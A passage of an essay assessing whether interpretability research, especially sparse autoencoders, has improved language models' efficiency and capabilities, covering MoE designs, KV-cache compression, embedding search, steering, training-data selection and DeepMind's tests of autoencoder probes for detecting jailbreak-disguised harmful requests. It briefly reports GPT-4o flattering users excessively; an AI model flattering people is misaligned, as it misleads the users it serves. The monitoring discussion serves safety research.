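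Some researchers have since tried to strengthen this by-product. In *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (2025), Yang and colleagues present MoE-X, which keeps few neurons active inside each expert and sends tokens to the experts with the sparsest activity. They report that it performs comparably to dense models on chess and language, and predicts text better than GPT-2. Matching dense models is encouraging for interpretability, but GPT-2 dates from 2019, so beating it isn't evidence of an advantage over current designs. In the forum post *a research bet on sae like expert architectures*, an independent researcher describes a project that builds on PEER and Monet. It aims for units like those of a sparse autoencoder that don't have to be extracted afterwards, though the researcher says it may fail.

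Gao and colleagues at OpenAI have given the clearest sign that findings about superposition could influence a more efficient design. They say they are excited about weight-sparse MoE models because these could be more efficient and easier to interpret, and they cite toy experiments by Chaudhari and colleagues in support. They also suggest that using only some experts at a time might discourage a model from computing in superposition. At the time this was a plan, and they were comparing the proposed models with their own very expensive ones, so even after a large improvement the new models might still be far less efficient than an ordinary MoE model.

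### Which ideas came first?

Most of the techniques behind these architectures are older than the research on superposition. Gao and colleagues trace MoE layers for language models to a 2017 paper by Shazeer and colleagues, and methods for removing unneeded weights to 1990. Monet builds on PEER, which finds its experts with a method that Lample and colleagues introduced in 2019 for large memory layers. These layers give a network a big table of learned entries and look up a few for each token. Superposition research gave the later designers a reason to combine these techniques and a way to judge the result, much as the recall tasks did for H3.

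The table separates a designer's acknowledgment of superposition research from a measured gain and from use in a leading model.

| Work | Credited influence | Gain over ordinary models | Reported use in a leading model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues' scaling theory | Yes, uses Anthropic's toy model | None measured, only anticipated | No |
| SoLU | Yes, names the superposition hypothesis | None, about equal with layer normalisation | No |
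| Monet | Yes, names superposition and dictionary learning | None on benchmarks, but easier to edit | No |
| Weight-sparse transformers | Yes, names superposition | None, at least 100 times more compute | No |

MoE models as a class would be the reverse case, since they have brought gains and been widely adopted, but their basic idea didn't come from superposition research. Newer versions are harder to judge. The worked example of 8,000 features favoured very small experts, which PEER uses, but an engineer could arrive at that design by trying smaller experts and seeing the loss improve. The same is true of memory layers and of methods that skip inactive neurons. Some of their designers may have learned from superposition research, but the resemblance alone doesn't show it.

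The published record probably also understates any success. Researchers who want interpretable models have good reason to publish a design that costs too much to use, because others can still learn from it. A company that used the same research to make its models cheaper would have commercial reasons to keep that secret, and outsiders can't rule out that closed laboratories have done this. Developers who release their models' weights have to reveal the architecture so that others can run the models, but outsiders still may not learn what inspired it.

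## Have sparse autoencoders helped developers improve their models?

Developers can benefit from dictionary learning without adopting a new architecture. A dictionary of directions can compress what a model stores, and the features a sparse autoencoder finds can guide changes to the model's behaviour or training data. Researchers have reported gains from all three uses since late 2024. Most of the gains are modest, and one of the clearest comes more from older signal processing than from interpretability.

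### Compressing a transformer's memory

As a transformer generates text, each attention head stores two lists of numbers for every earlier token, a key and a value, to avoid recomputing them. This KV cache grows with the length of the text and can fill a graphics processor's memory. In *Lexico*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2024) used sparse coding to shrink the cache.

A key of 128 numbers normally takes up 256 bytes. Lexico replaces it with a list of, for example, 24 of the 4,096 directions in a dictionary and how much of each to add. Each entry needs two bytes to identify the direction and one for the amount, so with two bytes of overhead the list takes 24 × 3 + 2 = 74 bytes, or 29 per cent of the original. Each layer has one dictionary for keys and one for values, and all users and prompts share them. Lexico leaves the latest 128 tokens uncompressed.

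The model can use the compressed keys without rebuilding them. Attention takes the dot product of each key with a query from the current token, and a compressed key is a sum of dictionary directions. The model can compute the query's dot product with every direction once, then combine 24 of the results for each earlier token. For one head, this takes 4,096 × 128 multiplications for each query, plus 24 for each earlier token, instead of 128 for each earlier token. By that count, Lexico saves arithmetic only when the text is longer than about 5,000 tokens. With prompts of 1,000 tokens, generating a token took 56 milliseconds with Lexico and 48 without it.

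The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. KIVI is a rival method that stores each number with fewer bits.

| Method | Cache size | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compression | 100% | 49.9% | 79.6% |
| KIVI, 4 bits | 38.2% | 49.1% | 78.2% |
| Lexico | 36.9% | 48.3% | 76.9% |
| KIVI, 2 bits | 25.7% | 40.6% | 67.9% |
| Lexico | 26.1% | 48.8% | 75.1% |
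| Lexico | 15.8% | 40.0% | 51.7% |

Lexico's advantage is clear at about a quarter of the full memory. According to the paper's abstract, it keeps 90 to 95 per cent of the original performance with 15 to 25 per cent of the memory, but these results support that claim only at the upper end of the memory range. With 15.8 per cent of the memory, the newer Llama model kept 65 per cent of its performance.

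Kim and colleagues say they drew on compressed sensing and dictionary learning, which signal-processing researchers developed long before anyone applied them to language models. They compared Lexico, their method for saving memory, with the sparse autoencoder of Bricken and colleagues, which did worse. On the text used for training, the autoencoder's relative reconstruction error was 0.20, compared with 0.17 for Lexico and 0.27 for random directions. Lexico uses a stronger algorithm to choose which directions to combine, adding one at a time to reduce the remaining error. Bricken and colleagues had worried that such algorithms might find features the model can't access, but that doesn't matter to someone who only wants to save memory.

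### Making search cheaper

Interpretability research contributed more to a method for searching embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a document or an image. A search engine finds matches by comparing embeddings, and longer lists take longer to compare. One common remedy, Matryoshka representation learning, trains a model so that the first few numbers of each embedding are enough for a rough comparison. OpenAI and Google both support it.

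Wen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Matryoshka*, left the embedding model unchanged and trained a sparse autoencoder on its output. Their method, contrastive sparse representation (CSR), compares items using only their 32 largest latents. It adds a second term to the autoencoder's loss to make different items easier to tell apart. For ImageNet, a standard collection of images, training took about half an hour on one graphics processor.

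The table gives average scores on three datasets for each kind of task. The autoencoder and CSR both start from NV-Embed-V2, while Stella is a separate model with shorter Matryoshka embeddings.

| Embedding | Active numbers | Relative search time | Classification | Clustering | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NV-Embed-V2 | 4,096 | 37.6 | 88.5 | 56.0 | 61.5 |
| Stella | 256 | 2.6 | 84.4 | 52.4 | 56.7 |
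| Autoencoder alone | 32 | 1.0 | 83.6 | 52.8 | 50.1 |
| CSR | 32 | 1.0 | 86.5 | 55.2 | 55.6 |

Wen and colleagues claim a 61-fold speedup over the full embeddings, but the search times in their table give about 38-fold. CSR loses little accuracy in classification and clustering but about six points in retrieval, the task a search engine performs. CSR was also trained on other examples from each test dataset, an advantage that an off-the-shelf model such as Stella may not have had.

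The paper presents CSR as a return to sparse coding, but also credits recent advances in training sparse autoencoders, including the work of Cunningham and colleagues. CSR's rule for keeping the largest latents and its method for reviving latents that have stopped activating both come from a 2024 OpenAI paper. The autoencoder alone lost 11 points in retrieval, and the extra loss term, from other research, roughly halved that drop. CSR is therefore a documented efficiency gain that is partly due to interpretability methods. It makes search more efficient, but not the running of language models.

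### Steering models and finding faults

In *Qwen-Scope* (2026), the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models presented sparse autoencoders as tools for building models as well as studying them. The simplest use is steering. A developer finds the direction $d$ of a relevant feature and adds a multiple of it to the model's activation $h$ while the model runs:

$$h' = h + \alpha d .$$

A positive $\alpha$ strengthens the feature and a negative one suppresses it. In one example, a Qwen model answered an English prompt partly in Chinese. The team found a feature for Chinese text among the most active ones and suppressed it, and the model then answered in English. In another, strengthening a feature for classical Chinese changed the style of a story.

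Two examples aren't enough to tell how often steering works, or whether rewording the prompt would have worked as well. But the Qwen team also used features in training. To stop models from mixing languages, it penalized features for the unwanted language. Endless repetition happens too rarely to provide many examples, so the team strengthened repetition features to produce more, then trained the model against those bad answers. These methods target faults that would annoy users, so they could improve a commercial product even if the model became no better at reasoning.

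Features may also reduce the amount of testing developers need. The Qwen team recorded which features each benchmark activates and used the overlap between questions to estimate how many are redundant. Across 17 benchmarks, the estimates had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with the redundancy the team measured by testing 26 versions of a model. MATH, a set of competition problems, activated 63 per cent of the features that GSM8K did, while GSM8K activated only 10 per cent of MATH's. The team concluded that a developer who already uses MATH could drop GSM8K and lose little information. Hobbhahn and Chan had warned about this kind of reduction in trial and error.

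Companies can often fix a fault without tools like sparse autoencoders. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts discusses how OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users to an extreme degree. As far as the public knows, people noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the training and the system prompt, without examining any features or circuits.

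### Choosing what a model trains on

The best evidence that sparse autoencoders can improve a language model comes from reinforcement learning on maths problems. *Teach the Way It Thinks* (Jing, Dai and colleagues, 2026) used GRPO, an algorithm in which a model writes several answers to each problem and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. The paper's method, SAERL, chooses and arranges the problems beforehand.

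1. A small model attempts each problem. The researchers calculate how training on its answers would change the model, and express that change in terms of the autoencoder's features.
2. They keep problems that would cause a large change and drop any whose effect closely resembles that of a stronger one. They also keep the problems that the small model always fails.
3. They group the problems by the features they activate and order each group from easy to hard. Each batch then comes mostly from one group.

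About 43 per cent of the original 103,000 problems remained. A model with 1.5 billion parameters reached an average accuracy of 52.6 per cent on six maths tests, compared with 49.5 per cent for ordinary GRPO on the full dataset, and needed 42 per cent fewer training steps to reach a target accuracy. A model with 7 billion parameters improved from 60.0 to 61.9 per cent and needed 29 per cent fewer steps. The preparation used only small models, and running the autoencoder on the whole dataset took about an hour on one graphics processor.

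Jing and colleagues repeated parts of the method with the model's raw activations and gradients in place of features, because any sensible way of choosing problems might have helped. Choosing problems this way gave 50.8 per cent, compared with 52.4 with features. Grouping and ordering them gave 50.3 per cent, compared with 52.5. The paper attributes the difference to superposition and cites *Toy Models of Superposition*. SAERL is a rare case in which a paper both credits superposition research and measures what a tool from it adds.

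The gain may still be smaller than it looks. About half of the gap in the grouping and ordering experiment comes from AIME24, a test of 30 problems, where the scores differ by the equivalent of two problems. On the larger model, another method that used raw activations came within half a point of SAERL. All the tests were in maths, and both models were much smaller than leading commercial ones.

Swift and Psounis (2026), in *Follow the Features*, used a simpler method to select 100 examples for teaching a model to follow instructions. They ran a large dataset through Google's Gemma 3 12B and an autoencoder that Google DeepMind had released for it, and scored each feature $j$ as

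$$\text{importance}_j = \frac{\mu_j \lVert w_j \rVert}{H_j},$$

where $\mu_j$ is the feature's mean activation, $w_j$ is its direction, and $H_j$ measures how much its strength varies when it is active. They then chose examples that expressed the highest-scoring features strongly.

The results were mixed. In one test, another model judged the answers, and a Qwen model trained on the 100 examples selected using the features won 13.7 per cent of the comparisons. Training on the full dataset gave 12.2 per cent, but two existing selection methods gave 14.8 and 15.6 per cent. The test had only 300 prompts, so the lead over the full dataset was about five prompts. On standard benchmarks, training on the full dataset gave better results. For a Llama model, selecting examples using the features gave the best score from the judge of the five methods, though it was below 1 per cent. It also gave the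 worst benchmark score, slightly below that of 100 random examples.

Researchers have tried similar selection methods for images. *Rethinking Representativeness and Diversity in Dynamic Data Selection* (2026) uses an autoencoder to separate image embeddings into common and rare properties, so that the choice of training images can account for both.

### Google DeepMind's negative results

These gains came after Google DeepMind's interpretability team, one of the leading teams in the field, had lost much of its enthusiasm for sparse autoencoders. In an early progress update, the team had said its two main goals were to scale them to larger models and to do more basic research on them. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from the team reported that it was giving this research lower priority, partly because of the results of a test on a practical safety task.

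The task was to detect harmful requests, including ones disguised by jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into complying. The usual tool is a linear probe, which learns one direction in the model's activations from labelled examples. Smith and colleagues used about 4,000 prompts to train some probes on all the activations of Gemma 2 9B and others on only a few autoencoder latents. They tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks that had not appeared in training. They expected the probes using latents to do better, because a classifier with only a few meaningful inputs should be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

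The ordinary linear probe scored 0.999 on the new prompts, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. A single latent couldn't fit the training data. About 20 latents could, and they also worked on similar prompts, but they did clearly worse on the new ones. Retraining the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap. Linear probes also did worse on the autoencoder's reconstructions than on the original activations, which suggests that the autoencoder discarded some of the relevant information.

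The latents were more useful for finding faults in the data. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, and only the harmless prompts included questions. The researchers removed several such clues before training the final probes. Removing them also helped the linear probe, so the comparison slightly understates the value of the autoencoders.

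Smith and colleagues wrote that this result alone would not have changed their direction. They also cited other groups' negative results on probing, steering and unlearning (removing knowledge from a model), and the shortage of convincing successes. They suspected the field had invested too much in sparse autoencoders, but still recommended them for investigating puzzling behaviour.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion from a wider range of datasets. Autoencoders occasionally outperformed simpler methods on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of simpler methods gave no consistent improvement. Simpler methods could also find faults in datasets. In a forum post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers say that promising results repeatedly misled them, then disappeared once they found a strong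 baseline. Their work isn't fully independent of Google DeepMind's, because Rajamanoharan and Nanda took part in both projects.

The same caution applies to claims that sparse autoencoder features help developers. The Qwen team used a few features to build a detector for toxic English text. Its F1 score, which falls with both missed cases and false alarms, was above 0.90. A linear probe might have done as well or better, so the score doesn't show that using features was an advantage.

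### Does a weak tool mean a low risk?

Later tests have given more reason to doubt that autoencoders find a model's own features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created artificial data with known features, and the autoencoders recovered only 9 per cent of them. Yet SAERL and CSR, which also use autoencoders, produced measurable gains.

A weak tool is of limited use to both safety researchers and developers. If an ordinary probe detects harmful intent better than an autoencoder does, the autoencoder adds little to a safety team's monitoring. A developer who wants to find and strengthen a useful concept would probably choose the probe as well. This fits Bushnaq's view in 2023 that interpretability had been harmless because it was weak.

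But some uses tolerate errors much better than others. Suppose a dictionary finds 90 per cent of a model's features, far more than in the artificial test. A developer who uses it to group training problems would probably keep most of the benefit, because the missing features would only make some groups less accurate. Missing features matter more for Elhage and colleagues' goal of showing that no feature for deceptive behaviour takes part in certain circuits, because a single one could make that claim false. If ten features were relevant and the dictionary had an independent 90 per cent chance of finding each, it would find all ten only 35 per cent of the time.

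Compression can tolerate even more, because it only needs directions that rebuild the activations accurately, whatever those directions mean. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh and Mathai, 2026) compares autoencoders trained on small amounts of data with ones trained on 500 million tokens. Reconstruction often came close to the larger run's quality with much less data, but the features needed more data to stabilise. For one type of autoencoder on Gemma 2 2B, only 2 per cent of features had a strict match in the larger run after 5 million tokens, and 29 per cent after 50 million.

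Imperfect autoencoders could therefore give developers small gains before the tools are good enough to support the strongest safety claims. Safety researchers can also use imperfect autoencoders, for example to find a misleading pattern in a dataset, where they can check each suggestion themselves. Low capabilities risk and low safety benefit are most closely linked when developers and safety researchers both need to know what a particular feature means.

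### What developers have taken from open releases

Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a large set of autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models. It released Gemma Scope 2, for Gemma 3, in 2025, the same year its team gave autoencoder research lower priority. Qwen-Scope added 14 groups of autoencoders for seven Qwen models. The Qwen team said it wanted to support interpretability research, speed up practical work on models, and help others find further uses. Because the team aimed partly to improve models, any resulting improvement isn't a capability externality.

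Swift and Psounis used autoencoders from Gemma Scope 2, which were trained on a Google model, to choose training data for models from Meta and Alibaba. The capability gains were small and uneven, but the experiment shows that a release can affect models other than the one it covers. This matters to a safety team that considers a release harmless because it covers only a small open model.

OpenAI's influence has come mainly through its training method. Its 2024 paper, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, described its GPT-4 autoencoder. Wen's team and the Qwen team both adopted the paper's technique for preventing inactive latents, including its loss weight of 1/32. Wen's and Jing's teams didn't need anyone else's trained autoencoders because they could train their own cheaply. Once the method was public, withholding large collections like Gemma Scope would have made little difference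 to the two clearest gains from autoencoders.
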